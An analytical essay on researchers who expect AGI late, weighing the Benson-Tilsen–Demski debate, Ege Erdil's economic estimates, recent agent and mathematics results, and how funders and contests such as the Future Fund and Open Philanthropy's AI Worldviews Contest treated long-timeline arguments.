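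That study wouldn't separate learning from deference, since new members hear arguments and opinions together. A reader of Clarke's post proposed an experiment that might. Researchers would ask people for a probability, show them somebody else's, and ask again. Under a simple model, people should multiply the two odds, so a person at 60% who meets another at 60% should move to about 69%. This is correct only if the two reached their views independently. Telling half the participants that both numbers came from the same forecaster would show whether people notice double counting, because that half shouldn't move at all.

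A survey could test for social pressure by randomly assigning people to answer anonymously or under their own names, and checking whether the named answers are earlier. The summit organisers may already have relevant data. The 59 published answers came only from attendees who gave permission. If others answered but withheld permission, the organisers could say whether the median of those unpublished answers was later than 2033.

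## Which safety researchers expect a later arrival, and what is their case?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on reducing existential risk from AI, yet he expects AGI about four decades later than the typical attendee of the 2026 summit. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023), he gave a median of about 2075. He estimated a 3–10% chance that AGI would arrive in the first ten to fifteen years, and another 40–45% chance that it would arrive in the forty-five years after that. He disliked giving numbers, partly because other people might copy them, and he wrote that he had almost no idea how much more people must understand before they can build AGI.

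His definition of AGI is demanding because the system must affect the world as humanity does, by working out how to make discoveries and then using them to build powerful technology. He accepts that a much narrower system, such as one that only searches for ways to manufacture things atom by atom, could also threaten everyone's survival. So 2075 is his date for AGI, not for the first AI that could cause a catastrophe.

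Ege Erdil's late dates come up more often in these debates, but he is a forecaster, not a safety researcher. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected AI to automate all remote work in about twenty years, around 2045. A month earlier, he had discussed timelines on the podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* with Matthew Barnett, whose own dates had moved earlier since 2022 (Erdil and Barnett, 2025). Erdil's median there for a different milestone, American economic growth above 5% a year, was 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

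| Person | Stated | Event | Forecast | Long timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | July 2023 | AGI that can transform the world through its own discoveries | Median about 2075 | Yes |
| Ege Erdil | March 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | Median 2055–2060 | Yes |
| Ege Erdil | April 2025 | AI automates all remote work | Median about 2045 | No, but only just |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 | No |
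| Abram Demski | 2025 | AI far beyond human ability | About 30% by 2030 | Gave no median |
| Thane Ruthenis | September 2025 | Language models transform the world or destroy it | About 20% | Gave no median |

Ord expects AGI later than the summit's norm of 2033, and he told Wiblin in July 2026 that it could easily be more than a decade away, but his median timeline is still short. Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, commented on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025) that he was surer than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. He still gave them about a 20% chance of becoming transformative or catastrophic. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed like the brain, has also long doubted that language models will become AGI. These doubts don't show when someone expects AGI, because a person who thinks language models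 are the wrong method may expect a better one soon.

### Are the important ideas still missing?

In 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski argued in writing for several weeks about whether anyone could be confident of an early date. Demski initially gave a 50–60% chance that AI far beyond human ability would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen said he would have disagreed with 15% too, but he found 60% baffling. In the comments he gave his own estimate as about 0.5–1% and referred readers to his 2023 essay, so two years of progress had apparently not changed his mind.

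Demski first compared successive models to students. The first GPT model, from 2018, wrote roughly like an elementary school student, GPT-4 was at about undergraduate level in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus was like a graduate student a year later. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

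He then argued that new training methods had already raised the limit. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what humans write. If people also rate its answers, it can at best improve until they can no longer tell which answers are better. Since September 2024, companies have released models that practise on problems with checkable answers. The companies keep the chains of reasoning that reach the right answer and train the model to reason like that in general. The limit then depends on which answers people can check, and it may be far above human ability.

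But a high limit doesn't mean models will get near it. Demski had found that a language model could explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, about as well as an interactive textbook. When he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way, it made basic mistakes. He suspected this was mostly a training problem, since companies reward models for answering and seldom for admitting that they can't.

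Benson-Tilsen thinks the deeper cause of the mistakes is how language models get their concepts. A child, he says, forms her own idea of a chair and later attaches the word "chair" to it, while a language model mostly takes the idea from what people have written. Demski pointed to an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in which models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the models had merely attached a label to a concept they already had. They never settled the disagreement, and Demski worried that people would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

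In his main argument, Benson-Tilsen claims that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about how to build a mind. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each design over whole lifetimes. He sees no strong evidence that people now have all or most of them, so he concludes that forecasters should spread their probability for AGI's arrival over a long period.

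Demski agreed that AGI needs ideas but expected them to be much easier to find. He also pointed out that a similar argument would have shown, before anyone built a bridge, that bridges were a long way off, even though steel is far more likely to become a bridge when engineers are trying to build one. People can now talk to a computer much as they talk to each other, which looks like strong evidence that some of the ideas have already been found.

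Whether it is strong evidence depends on what Benson-Tilsen calls the "missing update". When a machine does something impressive, people conclude that it is more intelligent than they thought, but they should also conclude that the task takes less general intelligence. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 10% chance that researchers have the core ideas. She expects a machine built on those ideas to hold a fluent conversation 90% of the time, and one built without them only 5% of the time. When she meets a fluent machine, her estimate rises from 10% to 67%. If she then learns that a machine without the core ideas would be fluent 60% of the time, by copying patterns from vast amounts of text, she should lower her estimate to 14%.

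The amount of text matters for the same reason, since a person learns to talk from far less of it. Demski used to think that language models were fundamentally worse at learning from small amounts of data. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a human learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked what was impressive about a much worse model. Demski replied that the researchers had small budgets and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. This seems a reasonable guess, but somebody would have to build the model to show it.

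Demski's last argument was that AI needn't match humans at everything before it speeds up AI research. If it does the laborious parts, human researchers have more time to be creative. He described a professor whose vision for a thinking machine takes thirty years and several generations of graduate students to build. If AI reduced those thirty years to a few weeks, researchers could try every neglected idea and quickly learn which ones worked. Even an AI that could only find and combine existing ideas could do this.

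Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI would speed up research, but thought it unlikely to more than double the rate of progress towards AGI. He argued that most researchers never have the kind of idea he has in mind and a lucky few have one, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. He also doubted that the leading companies were looking for such ideas. He compared Demski's forecast to watching the number of horses on a carriage double repeatedly from one to eight and predicting that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies.

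By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He thought that without new methods, even a 568-fold increase in the scale of training by July 2030 would give no more than a 10% chance of AI far beyond human ability. Large changes in training had come about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before it was settled whether AI would become a major help with research. Money for bigger training runs might run out around 2028. If the decade ended without success, he would expect slower progress afterwards and have more reason to doubt the whole approach.

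Demski's median had swung by decades before, depending on whom he was talking to, so his drop to 30% is weak evidence that Benson-Tilsen is right. It does suggest that 60% was hard to defend step by step. Benson-Tilsen's number needs defending too. Someone who knew nothing and spread AGI's arrival evenly over the next century would give the first five years about 5%. Benson-Tilsen gives them five to ten times less, so ignorance can't be his whole reason. He needs positive evidence that something important is missing, and the best he offers is that models learn inefficiently and do badly at new kinds of problem.

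Another objection comes from a LessWrong reply to *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, whose author used to think that failing to form new concepts would hold language models back, but no longer does. People rarely invent powerful new concepts, and books already describe the existing ones at length. A model that used those well might be able to improve AI, or defeat humanity, without inventing any. If that's right, Benson-Tilsen could be correct about creativity and still expect the danger decades too late.

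### Erdil's sums

Erdil argues that AI's effect on the economy is growing too slowly for a very short timeline, and he sees little reason for that growth to speed up before AI has automated much of the economy. His argument doesn't depend on AI still needing a new idea.

He first estimates how much money AI would bring in each year if it did all remote work. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The American economy is about a quarter of the world's, so he multiplies by four to get roughly $30 trillion, then cuts that to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. Its sales would have to double between seven and eight times to reach $20 trillion, which would take seven or eight years at the recent average rate.

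Erdil expects the growth to slow. He noted that Nvidia's annualized sales had risen steadily by $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and that at that pace they would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He finds this far too pessimistic and chooses a path between it and growth that never slows, with the growth rate falling by around 30% with every doubling. He cites internet companies as a precedent. Their revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following quarter-century.

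Erdil's timeline depends more on his assumed 30% slowdown than he admits. If the first doubling takes a year and growth then slows by a fixed proportion after each one, seven doublings take 26 years with a 30% slowdown, 15 years with 20%, and 10 years with 10%. Erdil writes that any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades, but a 10% slowdown gives a date in the mid-2030s. He does put the probability of full automation within ten years at about 30%.

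His second calculation is about computing power. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, he estimates, less than ten times faster at jobs like researching a report online, where evolution has had longer to make brains efficient. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each brain, humanity performs about 10²⁵. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024. If prices keep falling as they have, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second in twenty years, ten times the human total.

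This way of forecasting has produced much earlier dates with different inputs. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in 1999, assuming 10¹⁶ operations per second for a brain, and predicted human-level AI in 2029. The result also depends on how fast companies install chips. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says the world's supply of AI computing power has been tripling every year. At that rate, starting from Erdil's figure, it would match all human brains by about the end of 2031. But Wiblin doesn't expect the rate to last, because by 2030 the AI industry will already be using a huge fraction of all the chips the world makes.

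Most people with very short timelines would say that Erdil's calculations leave out the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Erdil has three objections. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so it will be about as hard for AI as other remote work. Experiments need computing power and data, which extra automated researchers don't supply. And many software improvements work only at large scale, so finding them requires a lot of chips.

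He gives about a 10% chance that, some time in the following decade, AI software will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. If his objections are wrong, he puts the chance at about 50%. Together these figures imply roughly a 20% chance that the objections fail, which is quite confident for arguments he calls "not very strong". Someone who gave the objections an even chance of failing would put the chance of such an acceleration at about 25%.

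A newer analysis by Redwood Research, which Wiblin describes, casts doubt on Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. It found that on METR's software tasks, AI has kept costing around 3% as much as a human, even as the tasks have become longer. If AI could do all remote work at 3% of current wages, and competition kept its price close to its cost, it would bring in $600 billion a year. AI could then automate remote work long before its revenue reached $20 trillion. Actual revenue would surely be higher than $600 billion, because software is among the things AI does most cheaply and people would want more work done at that price. But Erdil expected AI's cost advantage to shrink as it took on harder tasks, and it hasn't shrunk on METR's.

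### Which premises have held up?

One commenter on the 2025 dialogue thought Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had overlooked the best argument for his side, which was that language models could discuss almost anything but were terrible at getting things done. The commenter wrote that Claude had run a vending machine business worse than a high school student would have, and that models struggled to finish a Pokémon game made for children. They said competent behaviour as an agent would move them to at least 75% on short timelines, and agreed that handling realistic software tasks of more than 8–16 hours would count.

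A year later, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12–24 hours. That meets the reader's test, unless the tasks don't count as "realistic", and they might not. METR specifies its tasks clearly, and the people it times are new to the code. An employee who already knows the code might finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

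AI is still bad at running a business, but it is improving. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs, which tests AI in real businesses, has also put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them. The shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. The café's fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, though human owners also lose money on new cafés.

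These results weaken the commenter's case more than Benson-Tilsen's. Benson-Tilsen had already written that he wouldn't be very surprised if AI soon managed vending machines or drove cars, and that he would learn little about general intelligence from it. But the results count against a view common in late 2025, that agents would need some major invention, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, before they were useful. Wiblin saw no progress on any of the inventions people had named, yet agents became useful around December 2025. His best explanation is that companies trained larger models for longer.

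Mathematics is a more direct test of Benson-Tilsen's view, because he made a prediction about it. He expected that for the next few years language models probably wouldn't produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the performance of the models of the time using 300 times less data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, a famous puzzle in geometry. The model tried one approach after another until one worked. All the ingredients were already in the mathematical literature, though one came from a distant branch of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known.

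This result doesn't contradict the prediction, because a new proof isn't a new concept. It does undermine the impression, which Demski shared in 2025, that a model's attempt at a new theorem will usually contain a basic error. It also fits Demski's picture of an AI that makes discoveries by combining what people already know. He had argued that models would at some point have to invent new abstractions to get better at proving theorems. As AI systems prove harder theorems, it gets harder to maintain that they only recombine old ideas. The best test would be whether mathematicians start to use concepts that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

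The most relevant evidence on AI research itself comes from Anthropic. The company looked at cases where its researchers said they had taken a wrong direction, and found that its Mythos model suggested a better one 64% of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model did better only 20% of the time. AI systems judged the results. This modestly supports Demski and does little to undermine Erdil, who expected judgement to be harder to automate than code. Wiblin adds that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress, as one would expect if chips are the bottleneck.

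Mythos also provided early evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development. When it appeared, Anthropic's internal measure of ability rose about as much in three months as it previously had in six. Over the next two months, while staff used Mythos heavily, progress seems to have returned to its earlier rate. Wiblin thinks the jump came from training an unusually large model. He warns that these are only two data points, but they fit Erdil's expectations better than the view that AI is already speeding up its own development.

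Erdil's claims about revenue have fared worse. In April 2025 he estimated that the AI industry earned perhaps the low tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per H100-type chip, and he saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in more than $50 billion a year. Over the previous six months their combined revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year, while computing power was only tripling, so revenue per chip was probably rising. The price of renting an H100 had risen 50% since December, even though the design was four years old. It is now harder to argue that growth has already started to slow, though one extraordinary year doesn't show that it never will. Internet companies had ten such years before their growth slowed.

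Other forecasters have mostly moved to earlier dates. FutureSearch found that everyone it tracked who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Paul Christiano wrote in March that developments were around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021, and that transformative AI in one to four years was consistent with existing trends.

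Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But the largest gains were on big programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is catching up on work where success is hard to judge and takes months to appear. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions about timelines. If training on checkable problems also makes models much better at running a shop or choosing a research programme, very little of the case for a late date will remain. Otherwise, Erdil's date of 2045 could still be about right.

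### What would they have the field do?

Benson-Tilsen doesn't think a later date makes AI less dangerous. He expects AGI to kill everyone if it comes before people solve alignment, and thinks nobody has good reason to believe that any current idea would work. Sceptics outside the field have often used a late date to argue that the danger doesn't deserve much attention, as in the debates before ChatGPT that Toner recalls. Some people doubt only the date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, for example, argues from AI's poor scores on visual puzzles and its everyday mistakes, a kind of evidence that has not held up well over time. Someone could accept a forecast like that and still agree with Benson-Tilsen about the danger.

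He wants to ban AGI development now. In the dialogue he gave less than a 4% chance that the leading companies' current work would produce AGI by 2030, but he said the chance was obviously above 0.1% and that nobody may take even that much risk with everyone's life. Demski, whose estimate was many times higher, also called for a halt. So a person can support an immediate stop without thinking that AGI is likely to come soon, if they think a small chance of extinction justifies one.

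Benson-Tilsen mainly wants more work on projects that would take twenty or fifty years to help, and argues that the field would neglect such work even if everyone had the right forecast. Suppose ten funders each have $1 million, and all agree that 80% of the money should go to projects that help within ten years and 20% to slower ones. If each funder makes the sensible choice of giving everything to the project it ranks highest, the fast projects get all $10 million and the slow ones get nothing, although every funder wanted the slow ones to get $2 million. Researchers notice this and stop proposing slow projects, so funders then see no good ones to support.

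This seems right, though limited, and it doesn't depend on his median of 2075. Benson-Tilsen adds that many people can do nothing useful if AGI arrives within five years. They would do better to work on something that would help if it arrives later than to worry about an early arrival.

Of the slow projects, he cares most about making people more intelligent. He argues that if alignment is too hard for today's researchers but not for much cleverer ones, getting those researchers a year sooner is almost as good as delaying AGI by a year. By December 2025 he was asking people to donate to the Berkeley Genomics Project, which fits this priority. If enhancement works only on people who aren't born yet, the first of them will start their research careers more than twenty years after the technology is ready. That would be far too late if AGI arrives by the summit's date of 2033, but could leave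 them decades to work if it arrives in 2075.

He also wants people to get much better at talking to those who are building AGI. He imagines someone who understands a developer so well that the developer can bear to hear that success would kill everyone. He admits that this is an extremely high bar and that a clumsy attempt could make later ones harder. The skill might also take years to learn, so this is another kind of work that few people will start if they think they have only until 2030.

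Erdil expects rapid acceleration only after AI has automated much of the economy. If he is right, governments and the public would see AI take over a great many jobs before the most dangerous period began. His essay doesn't advise safety researchers, but those who accept his forecast would have more reason to prepare laws and institutions that could use this warning, and less reason to plan for a secret breakthrough inside one company. Erdil estimates about a one-in-ten chance that the warning won't come.

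## Are researchers with long timelines heard, sidelined or absent?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose median estimate for AGI is about 2075, publishes long essays on the field's main forum. Abram Demski spent weeks answering him in 2025 and then cut his own estimate for 2030 roughly in half. Few researchers get that much attention from someone who disagrees with them. But a good argument online can still leave the field's grants and hiring plans unchanged.

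In this section, researchers with long timelines count as heard if they publish in venues the field reads, prominent people respond to their arguments, and they can influence funding or other people's plans. They are sidelined if others tolerate their views but don't respond to them or act on them. They are absent if they never joined the field or have left it.

The condition about money comes from Yudkowsky, who asked whether people with short timelines had ever controlled Open Philanthropy's money or had merely been allowed to speak. Now that short timelines are the popular view, it seems fair to apply the same test to people with long timelines.

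### Who gets an answer?

Toby Ord's median of 2038 is later than most in the field, and his essay *Broad Timelines* has been very well received. He gave a version of it as a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, and one listener wrote afterwards that it may have sped up their thinking about a key life decision. Ryan Greenblatt's reply to the essay agreed with many of its points but explained why he thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded a long interview with Ord, and the notes to Wiblin's own 2026 episode on timelines link to the essay.

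People in the field have also publicly moved their forecasts later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lost ground in the second half of 2025. In early 2026, many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. The shift towards later dates in 2025 would have been unlikely if people were afraid to say that their timelines had lengthened. Most of the movement was probably from one short timeline to another, though, so it is weak evidence of how the field treats someone with a median of 2070.

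Lesser-known sceptics get a more mixed response. In the online discussion of the 2026 summit survey, Buck Shlegeris gave a reasonable amount of attention to a stranger who doubted early dates, but they didn't debate the dates. The sceptic asked for his median on a particular Metaculus question. Shlegeris apologised and said he didn't want to spend time working out the question's exact terms, but he named a published model close to his views. He also answered a second question, putting the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The sceptic then asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt whether any bet against early transformative AI would suit both sides.

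Invitations to events are harder to judge. One critic of the summit's guest list proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school of thought, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. The critic's examples were Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka for the circle around MIRI, Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning, and Ben Hoffman and Michael Vassar for researchers who study the social side of safety. None of them is known mainly for expecting AGI late, so even someone looking for missing dissenters didn't seem to consider long timelines a school of thought that should be represented.

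### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered to pay people who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, wrote that its interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that others hadn't examined enough. He thought it really possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow". If so, he wanted to find out quickly, because the answer would affect how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

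| Question | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers build AGI by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will developers build AGI by 2100? | 60% | 30% | Not offered |
| If AGI comes by 2070, will loss of control cause an existential catastrophe? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The fund used "AGI" to mean roughly a world in which computer programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or an equally large change in the world.

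The terms slightly favoured people arguing for a late arrival. To win $500,000 on the 2043 question, a sceptic had to persuade the fund to cut its odds by a factor of 2.25, from 1:4 to 1:9, while someone arguing for an earlier date had to persuade it to raise them by a factor of about 3.3. For the $1.5 million prize, the factors were about 8 and 12. The fund also expected entrants to doubt its impartiality, so it planned for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant could still get $200,000 or more.

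Beckstead, who ran one of the field's largest new funds, had a long timeline himself. He said that he spread his probability of AGI over the years to 2100, with about twice as much weight at the start of the period as at the end, and left some for later. A straight-line distribution with that shape and a total of 60% by 2100 gives almost exactly his 20% by 2043. It reaches 50% in the early 2080s, about sixty years after he gave his estimate. His colleagues did not necessarily share these numbers.

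FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned before the contest closed. Beckstead added a note saying that prizes were very unlikely to be paid. It is therefore impossible to know whether an argument for late arrival could have changed the fund's position.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy (2023) replaced the Future Fund's contest with a much smaller one, the AI Worldviews Contest, partly to give people who had begun writing for the Future Fund somewhere to publish. It offered $225,000 in total, with a top prize of $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or about the chance that loss of control would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI came by 2070.

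Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest and chose six winners (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Markets don't expect transformative AI within thirty years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
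| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI that hides its goals during training is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past cases give a starting estimate for AI catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Estimates of AI risk should allow for uncertainty about their inputs |

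The judges did reward disagreement. Schukraft replied to a reader that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, as one would expect from a search for the best challenges. But only one winning entry, the one about markets, was mainly about when AI would arrive. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on that question, was disappointed because he had expected three winners on each question, though he admitted the rules never promised this.

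Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argue that people who expect AI to make them much richer in thirty years, or to have killed them by then, have less reason to save now, so borrowers should have to offer them higher interest rates. Long-term rates were low, which suggests that investors expected neither outcome. This could mean either that AI with such effects isn't coming soon or that the market is wrong.

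Several readers were surprised that this entry had won the contest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had already published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it. Another reader thought no analysis was needed to see that markets weren't expecting AGI, because share prices and analysts' reports would otherwise have looked very different. Matthew Barnett thought the test was useful, but that interest rates might fall rather than rise if investors heard transformative AI was near, because their rush to invest in it would increase the savings available to lend.

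Sanders defended the argument and offered a version based on better-informed people. A company with a 10% chance of capturing a tenth of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years should expect about $10 trillion, yet AI companies in 2023 were worth far less, and Google had more people working on advertisements than on AGI. This was a fair point at the time, but it depends on the companies' valuations and hiring, which change, and the growth in their revenue since then makes it a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

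### "Less than 1% likely"

The best-known entry arguing for late arrival didn't win a prize. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the estimates.

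| What must happen by 2043 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| The world massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
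| Delays caused by AI don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, so neither was a safety researcher, though they called AI safety important and neglected. In their paper, they put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 41%, so their median was after 2100. Sanders later guessed a 3% chance by 2053.

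Prominent people read the paper and criticized it in detail. The longest reply came from somebody Sanders addressed as Paul, evidently Paul Christiano, who called the estimation strategy crazy. His main objection was that the steps can substitute for one another. He compared the calculation to estimating the chance that five random quantities add up to more than average. Each has a 1 in 2 chance of being above its own average, so requiring all five to be above average gives 1 in 32. The right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, excellent algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips.

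Sanders answered that the estimates were conditional, so they already allowed for progress on one step making the next one easier. This accounts for steps that tend to succeed together but doesn't address Christiano's objection, because AGI might still arrive even if one of the steps fails.

Christiano also disputed the third step, which lowers the result the most. According to him, the paper's estimate of the brain's computation implied that matching human eyesight would take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, but computers could already match people on many vision tests.

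Another commenter objected that the paper listed five events that could derail AGI but none that could help it. A sudden boom in investment, for example, belongs on the list if it could help as much as a depression could hurt. The commenter added three helpful surprises, gave each a 5% chance, and got a total probability of about 14% for AGI by 2043, more than thirty times the paper's figure. At 1% each, the total is still about 3%. These numbers are no better founded than the paper's, but they show how much the estimate depends on the choice of events.

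One reader defended the method, pointing out that businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the chances of each step, with decent results. The reader added that people had called the method a fallacy on the basis of two examples.

Sanders accepted some criticisms, including that he and Allyn-Feuer might have overestimated how far a war over Taiwan would set back AGI if chip production had already expanded elsewhere. But he complained that Christiano kept attributing silly beliefs to them, and Christiano apologised for the confusion caused by one of his questions. At one point Sanders apologised to somebody for seeming disingenuous and said he would stop posting for a while. It isn't clear what prompted this, so it's poor evidence that the forum drives sceptics away. The exchange did give Sanders and Allyn-Feuer a real hearing, since Christiano, whose forecasts the whole field followed,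 had read the paper closely enough to argue with individual steps.

The judges never published their reasons for passing over the paper. Its length can't have helped. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* notes that there was no word limit but that essays of over 5,000 words were considered harder to engage with, and the paper's authors said they were trying to keep it from becoming a book. The simplest explanation is that the judges agreed with the critics, but they may also have been more interested in arguments about risk.

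### Did the prizes change anything?

When a reader asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft said that the foundation had no single view and that the entries hadn't moved the judges "a ton". Another reader then asked whether any entry had changed even one judge's estimates or clarified their thinking, but nobody answered.

Mowshowitz expected the effort to go to waste, because the judges hadn't said which arguments they found convincing and which they merely found clear. Zach Stein-Perlman thought some of the winning entries were weak and worried that people would give them too much weight because Open Philanthropy had picked them.

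The foundation paid more for evidence about other people's opinions. Alongside the contest, it gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for its tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. Before the institute published the results, the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants to it over three years. The institute's experts now give some of the later dates in the debate, so the foundation has paid to find out that others disagree with it, though that doesn't mean it plans around their views.

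Holden Karnofsky, who had led the foundation's AI work, now expects transformative AI decades sooner than he did in 2021. His is the best-documented change of mind among the people who had led that work.

### Have people with late dates controlled the money?

People with long timelines easily passed Yudkowsky's test, read literally, at least until 2022. Karnofsky, whose median timeline was 39 years, oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and Beckstead, whose median was about 60 years, ran the Future Fund. Together they had a say over a large share of the money available for AI safety.

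This was more or less Yudkowsky's complaint. But people replied that Open Philanthropy aimed most of its technical safety money at early scenarios anyway. If so, work that depended on AGI arriving late didn't get much of the money even though funders with long timelines were in charge. For this question, what funders support therefore matters more than when they expect AGI.

One funder, almost certainly Coefficient Giving, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, according to a review of funders on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The 2023 contest and the separate prize together cost less than a thousandth of that. No public figures seem to show how much of the $351 million went to projects that need ten years or more, and no major funder has publicly stated a median timeline beyond twenty years.

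There are signs of interest in slow work. The funding interests listed in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* include preparations for a later arrival of superintelligence, which would leave more time for ambitious theory. They also include theoretical work by Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth that might apply even to AI far beyond human ability. The list doesn't show how much money any of this work will get.

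On Coefficient Giving's blog, tlevin took long timelines seriously but still advised a hypothetical policy student to skip her master's degree. Someone with a median timeline of 2075 would usually get the opposite answer if she put her own estimates into the same calculation. The method isn't biased against her, but it won't help her if grantmakers use their own estimates to decide on her grant.

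### Doctorates, fellowships and jobs

A doctorate used to be the normal way into research, but many people in AI safety now take a quicker route. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, received roughly twenty times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. One respondent to the 2026 summit survey thought most such fellowships worked as internship programmes for the AI companies, and wanted more effort put into recruiting experienced people who could lead organisations.

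Short timelines make slow academic work look like a bad choice. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere.

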